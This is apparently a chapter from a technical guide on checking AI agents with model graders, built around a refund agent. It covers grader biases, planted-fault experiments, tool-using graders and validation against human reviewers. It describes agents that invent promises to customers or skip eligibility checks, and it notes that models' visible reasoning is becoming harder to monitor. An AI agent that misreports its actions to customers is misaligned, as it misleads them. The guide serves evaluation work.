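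Over 62 test runs, the learned rubric reduced false passes from 9 to 6 of the 52 bad runs. With either rubric, the grader failed 8 of the 10 good runs. The difference in accuracy between the rubrics wasn't statistically significant, and kappa rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, close to chance. A program that failed every run would have been 83.9% accurate, better than the grader with either rubric (77.4% with the learned one).

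The grader had only 7 billion parameters, so a stronger model might learn better criteria. Some of the learned criteria are doubtful. For example, "Error-free tool usage" would fail an agent that mistyped an order number and then corrected it. The shop could use this method to suggest criteria, then have someone who knows the refund policy edit them.

Quinn and colleagues also added four labeled runs to the general rubric as examples, and false passes rose from 9 to 17. Adding examples can therefore make a grader worse, though this result doesn't rule out the short examples in the refund rubric, which illustrate a single criterion.

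### Length, order and model family

Even with a clear rubric, a model may favor an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. The best-known biases are toward longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from the grader's own model family. In measurements from 2026, the size of these biases depended heavily on the model and the test.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 graders it tested on pairs of chat replies, but warns against applying this result to other tasks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five graders preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models grading images and text were more vulnerable to length than to order.

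The shop can test its own grader by adding repetitive sentences to replies and checking whether any verdict changes. In a similar test by KC, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones.

Order bias can be very small in strong models. In *Reliability without Validity*, it averaged 0.020 for three Anthropic models and was 0.004 for Kimi K2.5. But verdicts can be unstable even when average bias is low, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In KC's English test, reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict on 37% of pairs, but changed how often the good answer won by only 7 percentage points. Grading each answer separately avoids this problem.

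A grader's preference for its own model family is harder to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *MM-JudgeBias* found that graders tended to score their own outputs higher. In *Judging the Judges*, however, graders choosing between Gemini and Claude text did not consistently favor their own family. A team comparing agents built on two companies' models can reduce the risk by using a grader from a third company.

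Graders from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the graded criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters disagreed on most of these criteria, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But combining the graders' verdicts never gave a significant improvement over the best single grader. The shop can't assume that a verdict is right just because several models agree on it.

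## How much of the run a model grader should see

The sample prompt for the truthfulness criterion leaves a space for the record of the run, and the team has to decide what to put there. The team could include only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, or every message and tool result. It could also have the model grade the run one step at a time, or give the model tools to inspect the shop's systems.

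| What the grader receives | Can detect | Can't detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final reply | A reply that contradicts itself or leaves the request unresolved | A skipped eligibility check, or a refund that doesn't exist | One short call |
| Whole trajectory | A skipped check, a wrong amount, a claim that no tool result supports | Anything the tools didn't return | One call that grows with the run |
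| One step at a time | The step where the agent stalled or wasted effort | Faults that depend on earlier steps, unless each call includes them | At least one call per step |
| Trajectory and access to the environment | Evidence missing from the log, such as whether a return label exists | Anything the grader's tools can't reach, or that has changed since the run | Several calls and a restored environment |

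### An experiment with planted faults

Hadi Mohammadi compared the first two options in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated support desk much like the shop's. The cases included full refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and four kinds of request that the agent should pass to a person, such as an expired return window. A fixed script handled every case correctly. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, issued the refund or escalated the case, and replied.

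Mohammadi then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of these runs and replayed the edited tool calls, so that the tool results were genuine. The test set had 50 runs for each of six fault types, plus 100 clean runs. Planting the faults gave every run an exact label without human grading.

Both graders used Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only grader was asked to judge the reply and told that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a fault. The step-checking grader received the whole trajectory in one call and had to check each step against the procedure. The "paired" columns give each grader's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals, in percentage points.

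| Planted fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only: flagged | Paired | Step-checking: flagged | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| Refunded more than the check had authorized | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
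| Stopped early and sent a holding message | Yes | 100% | 66 | 96% | 96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 | 18% | 18 |
| None (clean runs) | | 33% | | 0% | |

The reply-only grader could not have detected any of the first four faults, because the request and reply were identical to those in the clean original. It flagged between a third and three quarters of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean originals just as often.

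The extra evidence added fairly little overhead in this experiment. The step-checking grader read about 1,010 tokens per run, compared with 580 for the reply-only grader. It took 10.4 seconds instead of 3.5, partly because it wrote a longer explanation.

### Paired discrimination

The share of faulty runs that a grader flags, called its recall, combines two things: how well it detects faults and how readily it flags runs of that kind anyway. Comparing each faulty run with its clean original separates them:

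paired discrimination = flag rate on faulty runs − flag rate on their clean originals

The reply-only grader flagged all 50 early stops, but also 17 of the 50 clean originals (34%). Its paired discrimination was therefore 100 − 34 = 66 points. Paired discrimination equals 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate, measured on matched runs.

A score of 100 points means the grader flagged every faulty run and none of the originals. A score of 0 means it flagged faulty runs and originals equally often. If a fault doesn't change the grader's input, the expected score is 0, however capable the model is.

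The reply-only grader's recall on the first four faults depended mainly on the kind of case. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs where the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Mohammadi could plant a skipped check only in runs that ended in a refund, so the grader's recall on that fault was high. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, recall on the four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, but paired discrimination was 0 in both tests.

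Dividing the faults by severity still makes the reply-only grader look better at detecting serious errors than it is. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong outcome and 45% of those that didn't. After pairing, the figures were 39 and 5 percentage points, all of which came from the two faults that changed the reply.

Mohammadi also tried a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as a step-checking grader. It flagged 99% of the faulty runs and 100% of the clean ones. Because it flagged nearly everything, it would look excellent if tested only on known failures.

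The shop can measure paired discrimination with runs it already has. Runs one and three from the kettle case are a pair, since they differ only in the eligibility check. The team can make more pairs by editing one step of a good run and replaying the edited run from a clean database.

### Instructions and invented promises

The two graders in the main test differed in both their instructions and the evidence they saw, so Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model with each combination of instructions and evidence. When the model saw only the reply, telling it to check each step didn't help it detect the first four faults. When it saw the whole trajectory, its paired discrimination on those faults was 69 points if it was told to judge the reply and 100 if it was told to check each step.

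The missing 31 points came from the less serious faults. Even when told to judge the reply, the model flagged every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. The model needed the trajectory to detect any of the four faults, but the instruction changed the results only for the two that didn't involve a wrongful refund.

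Neither change made the grader good at detecting invented promises. The step-checking prompt required the reply to assert only what the tool results supported, and it listed unsupported claims as a type of fault. Yet when one reply claimed that the agent had also canceled a subscription, which no tool result mentioned, the grader checked all six steps, judged them correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The grader caught the one about an apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

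A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the time per run without a measurable gain. None of the three attempts flagged 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, so more votes would probably not have helped much.

This supports grading truthfulness in a separate call, as in the sample prompt. Mohammadi didn't test that design, so the shop should plant some false promises of its own, such as "you'll receive $89", and check whether the grader catches them.

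Code is still the cheapest way to detect many of these faults. A program with eight rules caught every early stop, invented product code, skipped check and wrong amount, and it flagged no clean runs. It missed the repeated lookups and the invented promises because it had no rule for either.

### Real faults

Mohammadi measured the sizes of these effects on one simulated support desk, using two small models run on a workstation. A stronger model might catch far more invented promises, but it still couldn't detect a skipped check if the reply shows no sign of it.

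The faults were also artificially simple, because each faulty run contained one planted error, whereas a real agent's first mistake often leads to others. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases as the agent, and the automatic checks found faults in 13 runs, all early stops. The step-checking grader flagged only 6 of these 13, but it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

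The reply-only grader flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs, but also 18 of the 47 that the automatic checks had passed. The step-checking grader flagged 4 of those 47. The sample is too small to rank the graders, especially since the checks couldn't detect two of the six fault types. But the results show that a perfect result on planted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes.

The grader's false alarm rate is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of the shop's runs were faulty, only about 55% of the runs the grader flagged would be faulty.

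### Long runs and sub-goals

A refund conversation fits easily into one call to the grader. An agent that operates a computer may take a hundred steps, each with a screenshot, and may fail long before it produces a final result to grade. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for such runs, with 305 tasks divided into 2,814 sub-goals. In one task, which has 13 sub-goals, the agent builds a spreadsheet with a chart, then uses it in a written report and a slide presentation. An outcome check would give the agent zero whether it failed at the first sub-goal or the last.

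People labeled every step of one recorded run per task, answering four questions:

1. Which sub-goal was the agent working on?
2. Could the agent still achieve it in this environment?
3. Did the step make progress toward it?
4. Did the step complete it?

Labeling one run took a person 5 to 20 hours, so the researchers looked for a model grader that could do the same work. They first used a separate call for each combination of step and sub-goal, without including the earlier steps. An average run has about 55 steps and 9 sub-goals, so the first question alone could take about 500 calls. They then tried one call per step, with a list of the sub-goals that earlier steps had worked on. This took only about 55 calls, but it was slow because they had to run one after another.

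In the end, they put the whole run into one call and asked for labels for every step. They did this mainly to avoid making many calls and repeating information, so their choice isn't evidence that one long call is more accurate. The design also limited which models they could use, because a request could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. With other models, a team could select the relevant screenshots for each criterion, as the Universal Verifier does.

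The table compares the strongest and cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, both at maximum reasoning effort, with a second person who labeled the runs independently. The first row is the share of sub-goals whose final status (completed or not) matched the original human label. The other rows are macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and "no" labels so that the rarer label counts as much as the more common one.

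| | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final status of each sub-goal | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Step completed the sub-goal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Step made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Sub-goal was still achievable | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Cost per run | | $0.82 | $0.05 |

Both models are useful for identifying which sub-goals an agent completed, and Luna costs about one sixteenth as much as Sol. Neither is reliable for judging whether an unfinished sub-goal was impossible. People labeled the agent's current sub-goal impossible in 15.3% of steps. Sol did so in 9.7% of steps without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning moved it further from the human rate. A team using these labels might blame its agent for failures that a broken environment caused.

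Step labels are most useful for finding wasted work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A grader that looked only at the final files would have missed this, even though it would have wasted the customer's time and tokens.

The grader also received the agent's reasoning at each step. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, as newer models solve harder problems without writing out their work.

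### Graders that act as agents

Even a complete trajectory may not contain the evidence a grader needs. Suppose the refund agent writes, "Your return label is in your account," but no tool result mentions a label. The claim might still be true if the shop's software creates labels automatically. A grader with tools can open the account and check.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced graders that are themselves agents. Three coding agents attempted 55 AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a particular folder. The grader could search the finished project and read its files before judging each requirement. It agreed with the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary model grader. Before discussing their answers, pairs of experts disagreed on 10 to 30% of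 requirements.

The ordinary grader's 70% agreement with the experts is a weak result. The experts found that the coding agents met only 22 to 45% of the requirements, judged one at a time, so a program that marked every requirement as unmet would have agreed with the experts 55 to 78% of the time, depending on the agent.

Arize's *Where agent evals are going* reports that the new grader got worse when Zhuge and colleagues gave it a memory of its earlier judgments, because one early mistake then affected every later decision that relied on it. The grader worked better when it gathered fresh evidence for each requirement.

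#### The same model with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a wider range of work. It has 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software, and 516 agent outputs labeled as successes or failures. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the environment as it was at the end of each run, so the grader could inspect the file or database itself instead of relying on the trajectory.

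Giving graders tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain depended heavily on the task. For GPT-5 mini it was 31 points on slide presentations but less than 2 on databases, perhaps because database agents' tool results already contain most of the evidence.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a grader that passed every run would get an F1 of about 67 on a set with equal numbers of good and bad runs. Tools didn't fully make up for a weaker model, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them.

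Raising the turn limit improved DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, especially when the limit was low. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. A team with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on a few more inspections than on longer reasoning.

The test favored graders with tools in one respect, because Shi and colleagues left out office tasks whose final state changed between replays. A real team may not be able to avoid such tasks.

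#### Learning what to check and when to stop

A grader with tools can still waste effort. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, finding one slide without notes is enough to fail the run. GPT-5.4 instead requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose better checks and recognize when it has enough evidence.

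VeriCUA divides grading between two models, a judge and a probe. The judge reads the agent's actions and latest screenshots, lists what must be true for the task to succeed, and marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If the evidence is insufficient, it sends the unresolved items to the probe, which operates the software and reports what it finds. The judge can use the probe at most twice.

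The researchers trained only the judge, first on another model's successful checks and then by reinforcement learning on desktop tasks. When the judge gave a verdict without using the probe, it received a larger reward for being right and a larger penalty for being wrong. This taught it to stop when it had enough evidence but not to guess. The judge had only one attempt at each finished run, because probing can change the environment and the researchers couldn't reliably recreate the original state.

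The table shows how often each judge agreed with a programmatic check of the outcome. All the judges used the same probe in each environment. Only the desktop tasks resemble the training tasks.

| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| 4-billion-parameter model, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Same model, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
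| 1-billion-parameter model, prompted | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| Same model, trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the checking strategy matters more than model size. The averages support this, but on desktop tasks GPT-5.4 matched the trained judge without any training. Most of the trained judge's lead came from mobile tasks. On web tasks, even the best judge was wrong more than a third of the time.

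The saving in tokens is clearer, since the trained 4-billion-parameter judge used 48 to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. Access to the environment also helped. The trained judge's agreement on desktop tasks fell from 82.0% to 74.1% without the probe.

Most teams won't train their own grader, but they can write better checks. In one case, the task was to turn off a presentation setting. VeriCUA's check named the menu that contained the setting, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Another judge's check named only the setting, and the probe hadn't found it after nine steps. The shop's grader prompt could likewise specify which table holds return labels and which holds refunds.

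Arize, which sells a grader of this kind, says such products began shipping in July 2026. Its list of open problems includes the cost of running an agent for every evaluation and the chance that the same grader gives different verdicts on the same run. The shop can measure this inconsistency more easily than a team testing desktop software can, because it can restore the final database exactly and grade the run again. The grader should work on a copy with read-only tools so that it can't change the evidence or issue a refund.

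For the refund agent, inspecting the environment is worth the extra work only when the grader can't answer a question from the log. The harness can send runs graded "unknown" to a grader with tools, and then to a person if the answer is still unknown.

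## Checking graders against human reviewers

To find out how often a model grader is wrong, the team has people grade some of the same runs. For the refund agent, the truthfulness verdict most needs checking, because code already checks the refund and the required steps.

### Labeling a sample of runs

A random sample has the right mix of good and bad runs but may contain few difficult ones. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups and draws some from each. Their groups cover passing runs, failing runs, every category in the rubric, and cases where the grader was unsure. The shop could include runs that the grader marked "unknown" or graded differently a second time. It also needs runs in which the grader found nothing wrong, because those will contain any false promises the grader missed.

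The sample should cover as many tasks as possible. Ten runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they reveal less about the grader than one run each of ten different tasks.

Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question. They used a quarter of their own dataset to check a grader that looked for refusals. Labeling can be slow. Reviewers for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a study of model graders that look for mistakes in agents' runs, needed about 20 minutes for each tau-bench conversation. At that pace, one person would need about 33 hours to label 100 runs, though judging a single criterion should be faster.

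The reviewers use the same rubric as the grader and read the runs in random order. They shouldn't know the grader's verdict or what result the team hopes for. A few practice runs with known answers help them interpret the rubric the same way as each other. For a plain fact, such as whether a refund call succeeded, Dubois and colleagues consider one careful reviewer enough. Judging whether a reply is considerate is more subjective, so it needs several reviewers.

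When two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the run or ask a third to decide. The team should keep their original labels too, because frequent disagreement suggests that the criterion is unclear. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta handles disagreements between reviewers and the grader for agents that answer businesses' customers. Meta corrects the label, clarifies the guideline or improves the grader, depending on which was at fault. If the refund agent writes "you'll have your money soon", and the reviewer passes it but the grader fails it, the rubric doesn't cover vague promises. The shop should fix the rubric before deciding whether the reviewer or the grader was wrong.

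Before looking at where the grader and the human reviewers disagree, the team should divide the labeled runs into two parts, one for revising the rubric and prompt and one for measuring the finished grader. All runs of the same task should go in the same part, so that the team doesn't measure the grader on tasks used to tune it.

The shop could improve its grader by reviewing the results on the second part, but it would then need fresh runs to measure the new version, because a new score on the second part will probably be too favorable. Dubois and colleagues, for example, reviewed their validation results, broadened their definition of an indirect refusal, and compared the new version with the same validation set.

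### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Suppose the shop holds back a random sample of 100 runs, and a reviewer and the grader each decide whether the agent's reply was truthful:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Reviewer fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 32 = 82 runs, so agreement is 0.82. Some of that would happen by chance. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a run 0.60 × 0.58 = 34.8% of the time and both would fail it 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of the time, for a total of 51.6%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

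κ = (0.82 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.63

Neither number shows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. The grader passed 8 of the 40 bad runs, a false pass rate of 0.20, and failed 10 of the 60 good ones, a false fail rate of about 0.17. A false pass is probably worse for the shop, because it hides a reply that misled a customer.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of runs that are good, as does precision, the share of the grader's passes that are correct. In the next table, the grader's two error rates stay the same and only the proportion of good runs changes.

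| Good runs out of 100 | Agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 97% |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 64% |

As the agent improves, kappa could fall from 0.63 to 0.40 while the grader's two error rates stay the same, and the shop could wrongly conclude that the grader has become worse. Those error rates, reported with their counts, are easier to interpret.

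### Correcting a pass rate

The grader then passes 70% of 1,000 new runs. That figure includes some bad runs and leaves out some good ones. If p is the true share of good runs, then:

observed pass rate = (1 − false fail rate) × p + false pass rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

For the shop, p = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.167) ≈ 0.79. The corrected rate is higher than the observed one, even though the grader's false pass rate is higher than its false fail rate, because there are many more good runs than bad ones. In 1,000 runs, the grader fails about 132 of the roughly 790 good runs and passes about 42 of the roughly 210 bad ones.

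The denominator, 0.63 here, is the same quantity as the paired discrimination in the planted-fault experiment, but measured on ordinary runs. Luo and Gao call it the net detection rate. The grader scales real changes by this factor, so if the agent's true pass rate rises by 10 points, the observed rate rises by only about 6.3. When the net detection rate is close to zero, the correction greatly magnifies any measurement error.

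The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new runs as on the labeled ones. If a new version of the agent makes subtler false promises, the grader might pass 40% of bad runs instead of 20%. The true pass rate would then be 69%, which is much closer to the uncorrected 70% than to the corrected 79%. Luo and Gao recommend measuring the error rates again after any change to the product, the customers, the guidelines, the grader's prompt or its model.

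A small sample makes the corrected pass rate uncertain even if nothing changes. The shop's false pass rate comes from only 40 bad runs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%. Those two values give corrected pass rates of 82% and 72%, before allowing for uncertainty in the false fail rate. The formula can also turn an observed pass rate of 90% into an impossible 111%, which is a sign that the measured error rates don't fit the new runs.

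Counts from a stratified sample have to be scaled, because the sample deliberately contains a different mix of passes and fails than the full set of runs. Suppose the shop labels 50 of the 700 runs the grader passed and 50 of the 300 it failed. Reviewers reject 8 of the first group and accept 10 of the second. The labeled runs then include 48 bad ones, of which the grader passed 8, for a false pass rate of 17%. But each labeled pass represents 14 runs and each labeled fail only 6. Scaling the counts gives 112 false passes among 352 bad runs, or 32%. The same scaling gives a true pass rate of about 65%, without the formula.

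### Three published comparisons

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of model graders on agents. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, using websites from five benchmarks. Six experts labeled whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. The most precise of the 12 model graders, which used GPT-4o, reached 69.8% precision on success and recognized 83.1% of the successful runs. The benchmarks' own code graders had higher precision, 83.8%, but recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs.

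Precision depended on what the grader had to judge. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in workplace software and 63.0% on tasks that required understanding images. Side effects were much harder to identify than success. When GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

The 70% figure is now largely outdated. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on runs from the same dataset, measuring how often a grader scores a random successful run above a random failed one. Chance is 50%. GPT-4o scored 75% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93%, although the two used different prompts and scoring methods.

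*Counsel* had three open-weight graders check each step of runs from tau-bench's retail tasks and a data-science coding benchmark, and explain any errors they found. Data scientists marked each reported error as fully correct, in the right place but badly explained, or not an error. Of the errors the best grader reported, 88% were in the right place and 65% were correctly explained. Pooling the published counts across all runs gives slightly lower figures for the two better graders, 84 to 87% for location and 58 to 60% for explanation.

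GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort was much more useful than Qwen3, though the two graders' percentages are almost equal. It correctly located 362 errors, while Qwen3 located only 216 in the same runs. At low effort, GPT-OSS-120B raised the most alarms of all, and 41% of them were false. A team that reads the explanations to debug its agent can also expect many of them to identify the right step but give the wrong reason.

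*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. The benchmark scores every step of a run for goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Three experts scored 50 steps on these four dimensions, giving 200 scores to compare with Claude Opus 4.8's. Kappa was 0.851 between the model and the experts' average, and 0.874 among the experts. Agreement was lowest, at 0.829, on whether the agent had checked its results properly.

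It would be a mistake to rank these graders by their headline numbers, or to treat the rise from 70% to 88% as progress.

| | Lù and colleagues | Pisupati and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's job | Decide whether a run succeeded | Find faulty steps and explain them | Score each step on four scales |
| Reviewers' job | Label the runs themselves | Check the errors the grader reported | Score the steps with the grader's rubric |
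| Sample | 1,302 runs | 1,131 reported errors in 225 runs | 50 steps, 200 scores |
| Main measure | Precision on successes | Precision on errors | Kappa |
| Missed cases | Measured as recall | Not measured | Included in the score differences |

Precision also depends on the success rate. Only 26% of the runs in Gan and colleagues' AgentRewardBench sample succeeded. At that rate, GPT-4o's precision of 69.8% implies a false pass rate of about 13%, which is lower than the imaginary shop grader's. If half the runs had succeeded, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 87% with the same error rates.

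The reviewers' instructions also affect how closely they agree with the grader. In *Counsel*, reviewers saw the grader's criticism before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it. In *ClawTrack*, the reviewers and the model used the same detailed rubrics. Experts wrote 40 of these, Claude Opus 4.8 generated the rest from their examples, and people reviewed the generated rubrics. The high kappa is good evidence that the model applies such a rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the rubric rewards the right behavior.

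### Errors in the human labels

Human reviewers make mistakes, but all these measurements treat their labels as correct. Rosset and colleagues, who built the Universal Verifier, had an expert recheck 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original reviewers had labeled successful. The expert rejected 8. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose an item with a phone screenshot.

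With only 30 runs, the true share of questionable successes could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. One expert made the second judgment, using Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, so some of the eight questionable successes may reflect a stricter definition of success. The expert checked only runs that the original reviewers had passed, so the test couldn't reveal good runs that they had failed.

Two outside reviewers labeled each of the 106 web runs in the verifier's second test, once before and once after seeing its verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome labels the second time, nearly always from pass to fail.

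Some of these changes were clearly corrections, because anyone can check the original mistakes in the record, regardless of who first pointed them out. One reviewer had passed a run in which the agent found a list of neighborhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another passed run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, but its search results showed a cheaper one than the one it chose. The reviewer admitted to giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct".

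The experiment can't show how many of the other changes were corrections. Rosset and colleagues didn't include any deliberately wrong verdicts, so nobody knows how often a persuasive explanation would have turned a right label into a wrong one. The labels for how well the agent carried out the task give some reason for concern. Of the runs that reviewers passed on this measure, the verifier had failed 32% before the reviewers saw its reasoning and 9% afterward. But the number of runs on which the reviewers disagreed with each other fell only from 29 to 28. If the reasoning had mainly helped them see the facts, they should have moved closer to each other as well as to the verifier.

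For outcomes, the reviewers disagreed on 18 runs instead of 22, yet kappa between them fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The mix of labels is probably the reason again, since the reviewers would agree more often by chance with more runs labeled as failures.

The shop could reasonably keep two labels from each reviewer, one given blind and one given after reading the grader's reasoning. The blind labels show how often the grader and an independent person agree. Reviewers can change their label after reading the reasoning only if they cite a line in the log that shows the mistake. The shop can also slip in a few explanations for verdicts it knows to be wrong and count how many reviewers accept them.

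Rechecking only the disagreements makes any grader look better. Suppose the shop rereads the 10 runs that only the reviewer passed and decides that 4 were bad. Agreement rises from 82% to 86%, the false fail rate falls from 17% to 11%, and the false pass rate falls from 20% to 18%, even though the grader hasn't changed. Some of the 50 runs that both passed may contain false promises that both missed, so the shop should reread a sample of those too.

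### Dividing the work between graders and people

People and model graders both make mistakes, so a team may grade more accurately by combining them. Luo and Gao compared three ways of deciding whether Meta's business agents had completed a customer's task. In the combined method, a person and the model grader label the conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the grader's reasoning. The table compares each method's labels with those from a separate audit. Recall is the share of completed tasks that the method labeled as completed.

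| | Grader alone | Person alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
| Agent A: recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent A: accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Agent B: precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Agent B: recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent B: accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The combined method was best on every measure for both agents. The paper gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for this comparison, so some of the differences may be chance. Only the combined method had a better reviewer take a second look at the hard cases. Sending a person's most doubtful labels to the same reviewer, without any model, might have produced some of the gain.

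The combined method can also hide a bad grader. Meta's grader had been in use for more than a year, and the measurements of its individual parts looked acceptable. When auditors first checked its verdicts on live conversations, its net detection rate for failures caused by the agent was −0.02, no better than guessing. The people working alongside it had been catching its mistakes. In later audits the rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.55, compared with 0.61 for people working with the grader's help.

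The grader did better on failures caused by the business never supplying the necessary information, with a final rate of 0.69 against 0.55 for people using its help. A model may be better than a person at looking for a missing fact in a long catalog. Luo and Gao don't claim to know what caused the improvement, since they were revising the guidelines, retraining reviewers and updating the grader at the same time.

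Reviewers also need continued checking. Luo and Gao put test conversations with known answers into the normal queue, without telling reviewers which ones they were. These regular tests led to more than 70 changes in who reviewed what. Reviewers' labels were also audited, but after a long plateau they no longer differed from the auditors' labels on any measure, and Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy. Perfect agreement with an auditor may only mean that the two sets of labels are no longer independent.

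#### Automating only the safer verdicts

A team can also limit the grader's mistakes by letting it decide only some of the runs. In Gan and colleagues' method, the grader scores how likely each run is to have succeeded. Runs below one threshold fail automatically, runs above another pass automatically, and people decide the rest. The team sets a maximum error rate for the automatic verdicts, such as 10%, and looks for thresholds that stay within it.

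To choose the threshold for automatic failures, Gan and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Score a set of runs that people have already labeled, and pick 40 candidate thresholds.
2. Draw tasks at random from the set, with repeats, keeping all the runs of each task together.
3. For each threshold, calculate what share of the automatically failed runs were really good.
4. Repeat this many times, and keep the thresholds whose error stays within the budget in nearly every draw.
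5. Use the remaining threshold that decides the most runs.

Drawing whole tasks matters because runs of the same task often have the same result. In one set of web tasks, a standard method that treated every run as independent would have automated 98% of verdicts with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks, the error exceeded that limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to at most 5%. If the shop runs 30 tasks ten times each, and results within a task are as strongly correlated as in Gan and colleagues' tau2-bench data, its 300 runs contain about as much information as 92 independent ones.

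With error limited to 10%, a small model trained for grading could safely decide 30% of the tau2-bench runs and 59% of the AgentRewardBench runs. Its actual error on new tasks was about 1% on tau2-bench and 3 to 4% on AgentRewardBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, could decide 70% of the AgentRewardBench runs but none of the tau2-bench runs. No grader qualified on a set of code repairs, because hidden tests determined success and the trajectories didn't include their results.

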